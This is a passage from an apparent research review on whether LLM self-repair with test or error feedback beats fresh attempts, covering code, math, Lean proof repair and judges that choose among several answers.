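| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 6 |

DeepSeek 1.3B solved a third as many tasks on the first attempt as Qwen 3B, yet it lost the same share of its retries. The loss was clearly smaller only for the two largest models. Model size may therefore matter more than first-attempt quality, though six configurations are too few to separate the two effects.

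### Test results against a placebo

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested whether the content of feedback matters on harder cases. The study used three models with 0.5B to 1.5B parameters and 290 model-task pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four more attempts, and a pair counted as solved if any of them passed both the visible tests and a further set that never appeared in a prompt. The choice of which program to keep was therefore perfect here too.

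İşcan's placebo was more elaborate than Verma's. In the main feedback condition, the model saw its best failed program and up to six tests it had failed. The placebo kept the same program and layout but replaced each failed test with a generic statement about good code. İşcan later added a condition with only a failure notice and no program.

| Added to the original prompt | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
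| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |
| Failure notice without the program | 23 |
| Failed tests without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic statements (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program | 8 |

Repair with real test results solved 15 more combinations than repair with the placebo, a gain of 5.2 points (95% interval 1.7 to 8.8). Its gain over fresh attempts was zero (−4.4 to 4.4). Fresh attempts outperformed repair with the failed program alone by 6.2 points (2.5 to 10.0).

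The failure notice explains little of that harm. With the notice alone, only three fewer combinations were solved than with fresh attempts, which could easily be chance, but adding the program reduced the total by another 15. Verma's failure-notice condition always included both the notice and the program, so İşcan's extra condition suggests that the program caused the loss there too. The program also makes the prompt longer, and İşcan's design doesn't separate the effect of that length from the effect of the program's content.

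Copying is probably not the only problem with feedback. When the model was shown the failed tests but not its earlier program, it had nothing of its own to copy, yet it solved 11 fewer combinations than fresh attempts did. It solved 12 that fresh attempts missed, and fresh attempts solved 23 that it missed. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so this difference may be due to chance.

İşcan finds a benefit from feedback content and Verma finds none, but their numbers are closer than their conclusions. In all six of Verma's configurations, models did at least as well with test output as with the failure notice, and up to 2.6 points better. Those points are percentages of all 378 tasks, and in five of the six configurations most tasks needed no retry. Of the 152 tasks that the Qwen 3B model retried, it solved ten more with test output, or about 7%, which is similar to İşcan's 5%.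 The 1.5B model solved no more with test output than with the notice. İşcan also showed the model up to six failed tests, which may give it more information than one does.

Together, the two experiments suggest that test results help slightly, roughly enough to offset the harm of showing the failed program. A researcher who compared test results only with a placebo would find that feedback works, but would miss that a fresh attempt works just as well.

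The benefit over the placebo is also not well established. İşcan fixed the hypotheses in advance, but they came from an earlier run on the same 290 combinations, so the new programs confirm the result only for those tasks. In a second sample of 60 other combinations, the placebo did slightly better, with three solved only with the placebo and one only with real test results. İşcan also noticed that, where an earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, feedback solved ten more combinations than fresh attempts did. But in later experiments on such cases, neither the near-miss programs nor records of what they did when run beat a placebo.

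### Advice that works without a diagnosis

A retry prompt can offer advice without showing the model its failed program. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested this with a 7B model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, a fixed rule chose a short piece of advice, such as to grasp the object before lifting it, and the model wrote a new program from scratch.

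Within five retries, the model succeeded on 85.3% of 252 initial failures with this feedback, compared with 68.3% with fresh attempts, a gain of 17.1 points (95% interval 9.9 to 24.2). But advice chosen for a different kind of failure in the same task did just as well, at 86.1%, and so did one fixed piece of advice per task. The model apparently benefited from general instructions for the task, with no detectable further benefit from a correct diagnosis.

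Those instructions could therefore have gone into the first prompt, like the missing requirement that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine. When Aphale and Singh put them there, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9% on 700 new scenes, although they also changed the wording of the request. A placebo that only reported failure would not have shown that general instructions were enough, because it contains no advice.

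General advice can also be wrong for a particular task. The robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, but the stored advice for failed grasps told it to aim for the centre. The success rate after a failure was 82.5% with this advice and 97.5% with fresh attempts.

When Aphale and Singh instead showed the model its failed program and asked for an edit, it fixed only 21.4% of failures. This fits Verma's account of copying, but the request to edit may itself have encouraged small changes.

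### Equal tokens, with no tests to consult

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-correction with repeated sampling at equal cost on math problems, where the model had no program to check its answers. It tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K (school problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

Because the loop had no tests to pick out a right answer, the baseline was a majority vote. Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question and calculated how accurate a vote would be over groups of different sizes. Mirzaei counted all the tokens each method generated, including critiques, and compared the method's accuracy with that of a vote using the same number of tokens. With the 1.5B model on GSM8K, for example, Self-Refine generated 1,784 tokens per question and scored 72.0%, while a vote over about six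 answers used as many tokens and scored 78.3%.

In Self-Refine, the model criticized and rewrote its answer three times. In Reflexion, the model first judged its answer, then reflected and tried again only if it thought the answer was wrong. Mirzaei also ran a forced version of Reflexion that always went through three rounds. The figures below are differences from a vote at equal cost, in percentage points, with 95% intervals that are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

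| | Self-Refine | Reflexion, forced | Reflexion, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) | −5.0 (−11.1 to 1.1) | 3.9 (−1.2 to 8.9) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) | −9.0 (−15.3 to −2.7) | 1.7 (−3.2 to 6.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) | −5.3 (−9.6 to −1.3) | −1.4 (−5.0 to 2.0) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 (−10.5 to 0.1) | −4.2 (−10.3 to 1.8) | −1.5 (−7.0 to 4.1) |
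| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2) | – |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) | – |

Mirzaei made 36 comparisons with the vote across all methods. No method was significantly better than the vote in any of them, and in ten the method was significantly worse after correction within each combination of model and benchmark. Seven of those ten involved Self-Refine or forced Reflexion. Only two remained significant after a stricter correction across all 36.

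Self-Refine did less damage than these losses suggest. In five of the six settings, its final accuracy was identical to that of a single answer from the same model. Either it fixed as many answers as it broke, or it hardly changed any. Nearly all of its deficit therefore comes from the vote's gain over a single answer.

The original version of Reflexion looks best in the table because it often kept its first answer. The 1.5B model accepted its first answer on all 300 questions, so it never reflected or retried. Its positive differences therefore compare one answer with another that used about the same compute. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. Without the rejection rates, a reader might have taken the 1.5B scores as evidence that reflection helps.

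Another of the seven methods tests the models' judgement more cleanly. The model generated eight answers and picked one as the best. Mirzaei compared that choice with a majority vote over the same eight answers, so differences in the answers could not explain any gap in accuracy. The model's choice was 5.3 to 17.3 points less accurate than the vote at 1.5B and 3B. At 7B it was 2.0 and 1.3 points less accurate, and both intervals included zero.

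A limit on answer length favoured the vote on MATH-500 because it cut off some solutions before the final answer. A method that submits one answer then gets the question wrong, whereas a vote can often still succeed using the other solutions. On the 109 of 150 questions where every method produced a readable answer at 7B, Self-Refine's loss fell from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. The measure of compute, however, favoured self-correction because it left out the tokens a model reads, and a model has to reread its earlier work to revise it.

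### Larger models

Training can change how a model uses feedback. *RLEF* (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models on competition programming before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with test feedback. The models had three attempts, either independently or in sequence with such feedback.

| | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| – after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
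| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| – after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before this training, feedback made little difference even to the 70B model, and the Llama models often returned the same program although the feedback pointed out an error. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) likewise reports modest gains, and sometimes losses, from repeated attempts with feedback at equal sampling budgets. After training, the Llama models made larger edits and gained 6 to 10 points from feedback. They also repaired fewer programs when the feedback came from an unrelated problem, so they were using the content of the feedback. Showing a model its failed program therefore does not inevitably make it copy that program, and models trained this way may not share the weakness that Verma measured.

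*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repair with fresh attempts in newer models on the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Each method allowed five attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests.

| | Repair | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

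The pattern fits Verma's finding that the disadvantage of repair shrinks in larger models, but it is weak evidence. Repair leads by about six problems with Scout and four with the 70B model, and Arimbur gives no intervals. The difference also may not come from the feedback, because the repair arm always used the model's most likely output while the fresh attempts used random sampling.

Arimbur also reports that repair with the 70B model used 112,000 tokens and fresh attempts used 231,000, but repair stopped at the first success, while the fresh-attempt arm generated five programs for every problem. If fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success, they would probably have used fewer than 80,000 tokens, assuming the first attempt succeeded as often as the model's first answer in the repair arm.

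In the same study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17.1 points from repair, the most of any model on HumanEval. The study didn't test Gemini on fresh attempts, so the gain can't be attributed to the feedback. Part of the gain may not reflect better programming, because the model's reasoning text sometimes prevented the software from extracting its first program correctly.

None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from 2026. The experiments on small models show that repair can do much better than no retry and still do worse than fresh attempts, so a study of a stronger model also needs fresh attempts as a control. They can't show which method would work better for a stronger model. Such a model may diagnose its errors better, and its failed program may be closer to a correct one and more worth editing.

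Easy tasks also can't show whether feedback works better than a fresh attempt. When Aphale and Singh moved from a 7B to a 32B model on one of their robot tasks, feedback and fresh attempts both solved the same 52 of 55 initial failures, so neither could have done much better. A useful test would need tasks that strong models often fail. Many of these involve long changes to existing software, where a fresh attempt means repeating hours of work and an edit may take minutes. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of attempts would then favour fresh attempts, so it would be fairer to compare them at equal time.

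## Proof repair with error messages from other problems

İşcan's placebo copied the layout of real test results but not their length or vocabulary, so some of the difference in outcomes could have come from wording. A real error message from another problem is a closer match. Li and Li (2026) used such messages in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* to study how models repair failed Lean proofs.

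Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. For a fixed formal statement, the kernel is close to a perfect reviewer because any proof it accepts establishes the theorem. Software tests are a weaker check, since a program can pass a finite set of them and still be wrong.

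The verdict still depends on a sound kernel and a formal statement that means what its author intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, the set of competition problems that Li and Li used. The kernel can also have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* describes one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. Li and Li used an earlier version, but they searched their 7,217 accepted proofs and found no added axioms, unsafe code or syntax extensions.

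A more ordinary mistake in Li and Li's first checking script had a larger effect on their results. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof step and only issues a warning. The script overlooked that warning, and the corrected version removed 224 of 3,197 supposed successes. All but seven of the 224 came from prompts that didn't show a failed proof, so the error had mostly inflated the scores that repair was compared with.

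### Four attempts after the same failure

Li and Li tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. They chose 167 problems that Qwen had rarely solved in earlier attempts, and gave DeepSeek-Prover 137 of these. For each model and problem, they selected one failed proof and its error message. The model then made four independent attempts under each condition, and a problem counted as solved if Lean accepted any of them.

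Each prompt contained the theorem and up to four other items: a retry instruction ("Produce a correct, complete proof."), a notice that an earlier attempt had failed, the failed proof, and Lean's error message. Prompts for fresh attempts added only the retry instruction to the theorem. In some conditions, Li and Li replaced the true error message with one from another problem, either drawn at random or matched by broad error type and length. In another condition, they replaced the failed proof with a failed proof of a different theorem.

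| Added to the theorem | Qwen, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
| Retry instruction (fresh attempts) | 45 | 34 |
| *Retry instruction, failure notice and:* | | |
| – nothing else | 33 | 35 |
| – failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| – failed proof and true error | 40 | 12 |
| – failed proof and random wrong error | 26 | 16 |
| – failed proof and matched wrong error | 27 | 12 |
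| – true error | 41 | 30 |
| – random wrong error | 39 | 32 |
| – matched wrong error | 47 | 32 |
| – another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

DeepSeek-Prover solved 22 fewer problems when given its failed proof and the true error than when making fresh attempts, a loss of 16.1 points (95% interval 10.2 to 22.6). Qwen solved five fewer, a difference of −3.0 points (−8.4 to 2.4) that could be chance. Lean accepted 106 of Qwen's 668 repair attempts and 110 of its 668 fresh attempts, but the successful repairs covered fewer different problems. A developer using Qwen with time for only one retry would therefore do about equally well with either method.

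Compared with the failure notice, showing the failed proof alone cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18 for Qwen and from 35 to 14 for DeepSeek-Prover. İşcan could not separate the effect of a failed program from that of a longer prompt. Li and Li's replacement proofs were typically slightly longer than the originals, yet with them Qwen solved 42 problems and DeepSeek-Prover solved 33. The harm therefore came from the models seeing their own failed proofs, not from extra text or failed proofs in general.

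Copying explains much of the loss for DeepSeek-Prover. When given its failed proof, it repeated that proof exactly, apart from comments and spacing, in 61% of attempts. If copying had only wasted those attempts, the share of accepted attempts would have fallen from 16.8% to about 7%, but it fell to 4.6%. Qwen copied its proof exactly in only 17% of attempts. The same calculation predicts a fall from 12.1% to about 10%, but its share fell to 5.4%, so exact copying can't be the main cause of Qwen's loss.

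### Useful feedback in a procedure that doesn't win

Qwen solved 40 problems when given its failed proof and the true error message. It solved 26 with a random message from another problem, 27 with a matched message from another problem, and 18 with the failed proof alone. The advantage of true over matched messages is 7.8 points (1.8 to 13.8). Qwen solved more problems with wrong messages than with none, so the advantage doesn't come from wrong messages misleading it. The true message therefore contained information about the failed proof that Qwen could use. DeepSeek-Prover showed no detectable gain from the true message.

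Qwen solved 45 problems with fresh attempts. It solved 12 fewer when Li and Li added a notice that an earlier attempt had failed, and another 15 fewer when they also added the failed proof. Adding the true error message then recovered 22 of those 27. The message was useful feedback, but much of its value came from undoing harm caused by the rest of the repair prompt.

Qwen did better with true error messages than with messages from other problems, so the true messages contain information it can use. Neither model did better with repair than with fresh attempts, though, so these results don't show that repair is worth running. A study that only compared repair with fresh attempts could have concluded that Qwen can't use error messages.

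The code experiments in the previous section show the same split, since real test results beat İşcan's placebo but only matched fresh attempts. Real feedback doesn't always beat a placebo, though. *Form, Not Content* (2026) trained small code models to repair programs and found that training on mismatched errors, the placebo, gave results indistinguishable from training on real ones.

The fresh-attempt baseline also depends on its wording. With only the theorem and a request to complete it, Qwen solved 15 problems, and repair's 40 would have looked like a large improvement. Adding "Produce a correct, complete proof" tripled the fresh-attempt score without any feedback. Qwen's typical response also became almost four times as long, so it may have worked through the problem before writing the proof. As with the missing instruction in Self-Refine, a fair fresh attempt needs the same instructions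 as the repair prompt.

Other changes of wording had surprisingly large effects. The failure notice alone led to 46 solved problems, about as many as the retry instruction, but the two together led to only 33. Five prompts that combined random words with the retry instruction scored between 42 and 49. I wouldn't read much into small differences between prompts, such as Qwen's higher score with matched wrong errors than with true ones when its failed proof was absent. Adding the true error beside the failed proof led to 22 more solved problems with the retry instruction, but only five more without it.

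Matching wrong error messages too closely to the true ones can weaken the control. Common syntax errors produce identical messages, so on 37 of DeepSeek-Prover's problems the "wrong" message was word for word the same as the true one. Those problems can't show any benefit from the true message, but without them the difference between true and matched messages is still zero (−5.0 to 5.0). A random wrong message avoids most of this overlap but may differ from the true one in length and type, so the two controls complement each other.

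### Up to 64 attempts

In a longer experiment, Li and Li prompted each model with its own earlier failed proofs. They used 11 problems per model and ran every repair condition ten times on each problem, with up to 64 attempts per run. The prompt included only the most recent failed proofs that fit, typically the last seven for Qwen and the last 18 for DeepSeek-Prover. Li and Li estimated the fresh-attempt score from 640 independent attempts at each problem.

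| Solved within 64 attempts | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and true errors | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and random wrong errors | 26.4% | 22.7% |
| Failed proofs and matched wrong errors | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| True errors | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Matched wrong errors | 57.3% | 81.8% |

When Qwen was also given its failed proofs, true errors again raised its score, by 23.6 points over matched wrong errors (interval 12.7 to 35.5) and by 18.2 over random ones (interval 8.2 to 28.2). Repair with true errors still scored 18.3 points below fresh attempts, but the interval for that difference (−41.8 to 5.3) includes zero. For DeepSeek-Prover the deficit was 50.7 points (interval 34.5 to 66.4), and true errors made no detectable difference when given with failed proofs.

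When the history included true errors but not the failed proofs, both models did about as well as with fresh attempts. Qwen exactly repeated an earlier proof in 66% of attempts when the history included both proofs and true errors, but in almost none when it included only the errors.

Eleven problems is a small sample, even with ten runs on each, because runs on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Qwen scored 62.8% and 67.1% on two separate sets of 640 fresh attempts per problem, and the gap came mainly from three problems that it almost never solved. When DeepSeek-Prover saw no failed proofs, it scored better with wrong error messages than with true ones, probably because of the same kind of noise. The bootstrap interval for this difference excludes zero, but an exact test gives p = 0.063, and only six problems contributed to it.

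Comparing equal numbers of attempts also favours repair, because repair prompts are much longer. An average repair attempt used more than 9,000 input tokens with either model, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh attempt. Li and Li therefore repeated the comparison with equal token budgets.

| Tokens counted | Budget per run | Repair minus fresh attempts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, input and output | 200,000 | −25.9 (−50.4 to −2.4) |
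| Qwen, output only | 20,000 | −0.4 (−19.2 to 17.7) |
| DeepSeek-Prover, input and output | 200,000 | −73.5 (−89.8 to −53.5) |
| DeepSeek-Prover, output only | 5,000 | −28.2 (−43.0 to −15.2) |

Qwen's loss at 200,000 tokens isn't statistically significant in an exact test (p = 0.066). Counting only output tokens understates the cost of repair, while counting all tokens equally probably overstates it. In *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of a proof-search system, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. At that ratio, a repair attempt would cost about 1.3 times as much as a fresh one for Qwen, and five times as much for DeepSeek-Prover.

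### Obsolete syntax and impossible problems

Most of Qwen's benefit from true error messages in the four-attempt experiment came from the 50 of 167 problems in which the fixed failed proof used Lean 3 syntax, which Lean 4 rejects. Li and Li separated these problems after seeing the results, so the comparison is exploratory.

| Qwen, problems solved | Lean 3 proof (50) | Other failed proof (117) |
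|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 31 | 14 |
| Failure notice | 21 | 12 |
| Failed proof | 8 | 10 |
| Failed proof and matched wrong error | 15 | 12 |
| Failed proof and true error | 25 | 15 |

The Lean 3 problems account for 17 of the 22 problems recovered with true errors, and for 10 problems of the 13-problem advantage over matched wrong errors. On the other 117 problems, the advantage was only 2.6 points (−3.4 to 8.5). When Qwen was given a Lean 3 proof, 74% of its new attempts contained the old keyword "begin", compared with 33% when it was given only the failure notice. The error message usually flagged that keyword. A standing warning against Lean 3 syntax, like the general advice in Aphale and Singh's robot tasks, might have helped as much, but Li and Li didn't test one.

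Obsolete syntax can't explain the benefit of true error messages in the longer experiment, because it caused fewer than 1% of the failures in runs that showed failed proofs. Among runs whose first attempt was not in Lean 3, Qwen solved 44.4% when shown failed proofs with their true errors, and 20.5% when shown failed proofs alone.

DeepSeek-Prover had a different problem with old Lean code. In the fixed set of its failed proofs, all the names that Lean didn't recognize came from a 2024 version of the mathematics library, and the library has since renamed them. An error message that identifies an unknown name is little help if the model can't produce the new one. DeepSeek-Prover's poor response to feedback may therefore come partly from its reliance on an outdated version of the library, and a newer model might respond better.

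Thirty of the problems in both sets were impossible under the test conditions. Their statements used a notation for sums that the current library no longer accepts, so all 6,360 attempts at them failed. They passed the difficulty filter because Qwen had never solved them. Impossible problems can't create a difference between conditions, but they make any real difference look smaller. Without them, Qwen's advantage from true over matched wrong errors rises from 7.8 to 9.5 points (2.2 to 16.8), and its deficit against fresh attempts rises from 3.0 to 3.6 (−2.9 to 10.2). None of the 30 was in the longer experiment.

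### Repairing one step at a time

Li and Li gave models whole failed proofs to repair, without training them for the task. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, tested a more specialized method. A small model proposes several candidates for the next step of a proof, and Lean checks each one. When Lean rejects a candidate, a second model trained on proof repairs receives the failed step and the error message and writes a replacement. They ran the search with and without repair on 1,990 theorems.

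| Candidates per step | Without repair | With one repair per failed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% in 30 s | 9.0% in 30 s |
| 3 | 20.9% in 55 s | 23.8% in 84 s |
| 5 | 29.9% in 116 s | 33.5% in 192 s |
| 8 | 34.8% in 201 s | 38.7% in 367 s |

Repair raised the score at every number of candidates, but the advantage mostly disappears at equal time. Search with five candidates and repair solved 33.5% of theorems in an average of 192 seconds, while search with eight candidates and no repair solved 34.8% in 201 seconds. Repair is clearly worthwhile at one candidate per step, where it adds almost no time. With eight candidates, repair scored higher than any search without it but took 367 seconds, and nobody tested whether a search without repair could do as well by using that time to try more candidates.

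Deng and colleagues also didn't test error messages from other theorems. The gain might come from the error message, or from adding a second model with 4 billion parameters that can propose good steps on its own. Giving that model another theorem's error message would help separate these two effects.

Newer general-purpose models also gain from search with Lean's feedback. Acharya and colleagues tested a system that samples five proofs of each theorem, then continues from the steps that Lean accepted. On miniF2F, the search raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score from 71.7% to 86.9% and GPT-6 Luna's from 61.1% to 82.8%. But the search could generate up to 60 more proofs for each unsolved theorem, while sampling without search was limited to five proofs per theorem.

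In total, the search added 37 theorems for Haiku and 53 for Luna. Without Lean's error messages, the system proved only four or five fewer theorems. Automated proof tools, rather than the language model, completed the proofs for 12 of Haiku's additional theorems and 25 of Luna's. Fresh sampling with the same extra budget, followed by the same automated tools, would show how much of the remaining gain comes from using Lean's feedback.

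## Choosing among several answers, and the limits of the tests that judge them

Lean can filter any number of attempted proofs because it accepts only valid ones. Most tasks have no such checker, so a system that writes several answers needs another way to choose one, usually a language model that scores or compares them. This reviewer sends no feedback to the generator, so the controls are simple. A random reviewer picks one of the k answers uniformly at random, and a perfect reviewer picks a correct answer whenever the k answers include one.

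An experimenter can calculate the random and perfect scores by counting right answers. Suppose a generator writes eight answers to each of four tasks, and 8, 6, 1 and 0 of them are right. A random pick is right 15/32 of the time, or 46.9%, which is the average accuracy of a single answer. A perfect pick solves three of the four tasks, or 75%, which is pass@8. A selector that chose a wrong answer whenever it could would still solve the first task, for a score of 25%. Real selectors can therefore score anywhere from 25% to 75%, and some may do worse than a random pick. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) marks both the random and perfect scores on its charts.

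### Eight patches for each software problem

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the generator never sees. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had the small model GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each problem. The same model then voted on each patch separately, and patches with too little support dropped out. It compared the remaining patches in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and a patch won only if the model preferred it both times. The system submitted the patch with the most wins.

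The headline scores are 67.0% for a single attempt, 76.4% for the selected patch and 79.0% for a perfect pick. By these figures, selection gained 9.4 of the 12.0 available points, or 78%.

But the 67.0% comes from a separate run, and a random pick from the actual eight patches scores 68.4%. The selector therefore gained 8.0 of the 10.6 points available, or 75.5%. The correction is small because this selector is good, but it would matter more for a weak one. Measured from 67.0%, even a random pick would appear to capture 12% of the available gain, and a rule that picks the patch most similar to the others would appear to capture 25% instead of 15%. The 76.4% is also slightly inflated, because it is the best result from several settings that Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared on the same 500 problems, the lowest of which scored 74.6%.

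The baseline makes a larger difference in another of their experiments. Letting a judge read the project's code while it compared patches by Qwen3.6-27B raised the score from 67.0% to 69.6%. They report this as an increase from 24% to 40% of the available gain, which implies that a random pick scores about 63%. Elsewhere they give a random-pick score of 66.4% for a pool from the same model with the same perfect score of 79.2%. On that baseline the shares are 5% and 25%, so the judge without access to the code was barely better than chance. Reading the code adds 2.6 points on either baseline.

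With a simpler selector that only compared pairs, they got these scores for four generators:

| Generator | Random | Most similar patch | Selector | Perfect | Selector's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

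The selector beat a random pick in all four pools, but in the Gemma pool it scored lower than both the similarity rule and the rule of submitting the shortest patch (62.8%). The shortest-patch rule is not reliable in general, since it scored 29.4% in the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool, far below a random pick.

The first of Gemma's eight patches scored 61.8%, higher than the selector. If the eight runs were interchangeable, the first would score about 56%, with a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points. The 5.8-point gap is too large to be luck, so the first run probably differed from the others. The selector breaks ties in favour of earlier patches, so part of its five-point lead over a random pick may come from that difference. Shuffling the patches before selection would remove this advantage.

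Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that a judge only slightly better than chance can be made reliable by taking a majority of repeated votes. If the judge picks the right answer with probability 1/2 + σ, a majority of r independent votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). But in the GPT-5.4 nano pool, one vote per pair scored 75.5%, three scored 76.2% and fifteen scored 75.9%. The judge evidently repeats its mistakes, so the votes aren't independent, and using more than three takes more compute without improving accuracy.

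Generating the eight patches cost about $0.90 per problem, or about $0.11 per attempt. Eight attempts with three votes per pair cost $1.10, about ten times the price of one attempt. The selector's lead over a random pick shows what the judgement adds once the eight patches exist, but a developer would compare it with other ways to spend the same money, such as using a larger model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% at a reported $1.05 per problem, although under different settings.

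### What a majority vote controls for

When answers are short, the most common one is often right, and a majority vote picks it without anyone reading the answers. A judge's lead over a random pick can come from favoring the most common answer as well as from examining the answers. Its lead over a majority vote is better evidence that examining them helped.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a small Qwen2.5 model answer 1,319 questions from GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems. They used another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the judge.

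| Answers in the pool | Random | Majority vote | Judge scores each answer | Judge compares pairs | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 49.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 59.7% | 61.2% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 49.1% | 66.9% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 83.6% |

A vote over two answers hardly helps, because two different answers leave no majority. With eight answers, the judge that scored each one separately did worse than the vote, though it beat a random pick by almost 14 points. On 93% of questions, several answers tied for its highest score. Comparing the answers in pairs beat the vote by 8.6 points.

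The vote doesn't control for compute. The eight answers took about 2,600 output tokens per question, and the judge used another 136,600, enough for a vote over more than 400 answers. Votes usually stop improving long before that, so the judge would probably still do better, but the experiment doesn't test this. The vote also doesn't control for the judge's own ability to solve the problems. Qwen3-1.7B belongs to a newer family than the generator and may have solved many of them itself. As with Tanveer's cross-family reviewer, having the judge answer the questions alone would check this.

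*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) measures a selector by how many answers a perfect selector would need to reach the same score. Its selector chooses among eight patches for SWE-bench Verified and does about as well as a perfect selector would with 2.2 patches. On GSM-Plus, comparing eight answers in pairs does as well as a perfect selector with about four answers, and majority vote does as well as one with between two and three. This measure makes the waste from imperfect selection easy to see, since the generator still has to write all eight answers.

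Two patches or programs are rarely identical, so code needs a different baseline. For the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used the public tests that come with each problem. Choosing a program that passed those tests scored 75.2%, the same as the model judge, compared with 70.2% for a single program. In Blocksworld, the block-moving puzzle from the GPT-4 experiments, a plan checker and the judge both reached 99.0%, but the judge's system used six times as many tokens. Without these baselines, both results would look like successes for model judgement.

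Selection can also lower the score. In CommonGen, a task whose answers must include certain concepts, the first answer succeeded 80.5% of the time and the selected one 73.0%. The judge's selection criteria evidently conflicted with the requirement the scorer checked.

### Finer scores and mixed pools

Tied scores discard information that the judge may have. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces ties by using the probability that a language model assigns to each mark it could give. The method averages 20 possible marks, weighted by these probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. It repeats this for three criteria and runs a tournament among the candidates.

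In one example, the judge compared a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. With ordinary marks from 1 to 5, it gave both the same mark in 88 of 100 trials and favoured the correct one in the other 12. If a coin toss settled the ties, the correct attempt would win about 56 times. With the averaged marks, the correct attempt won 77 times.

| | Answers | Random | Selected | Perfect | Share of the available gain |
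|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

Terminal-Bench V2 has only 89 tasks, all in a computer's command line, so the three scores correspond to about 74, 77 and 82 tasks. The number of tasks solved by a random pick has a standard deviation of up to 2.7, so luck could produce a gain of three. A larger experiment on the same benchmark is more convincing. It used 20 attempts per task from another system, and a random pick scored 52.6% while the tournament scored 67.1%, a difference of about 13 tasks. On MedAgentBench, which simulates work with medical records, selection raised the score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

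For SWE-bench Verified, the three patches came from three different models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% alone, and the other two scored 75.8% each. Always submitting the Opus patch is a baseline, which algorithm selection researchers call the single best solver. The judge beats this baseline by 1.4 points, or seven problems.

Kwok and colleagues also tested the method with an agent program called Terminus-2. The judge chose among attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex and scored 71.2%. They compare this with single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 (62.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.5%), but because the attempts came from different models, these comparisons can't show how much the judge added. Comparing the judge's picks with random picks from the same GPT-5.3-Codex attempts would show that.

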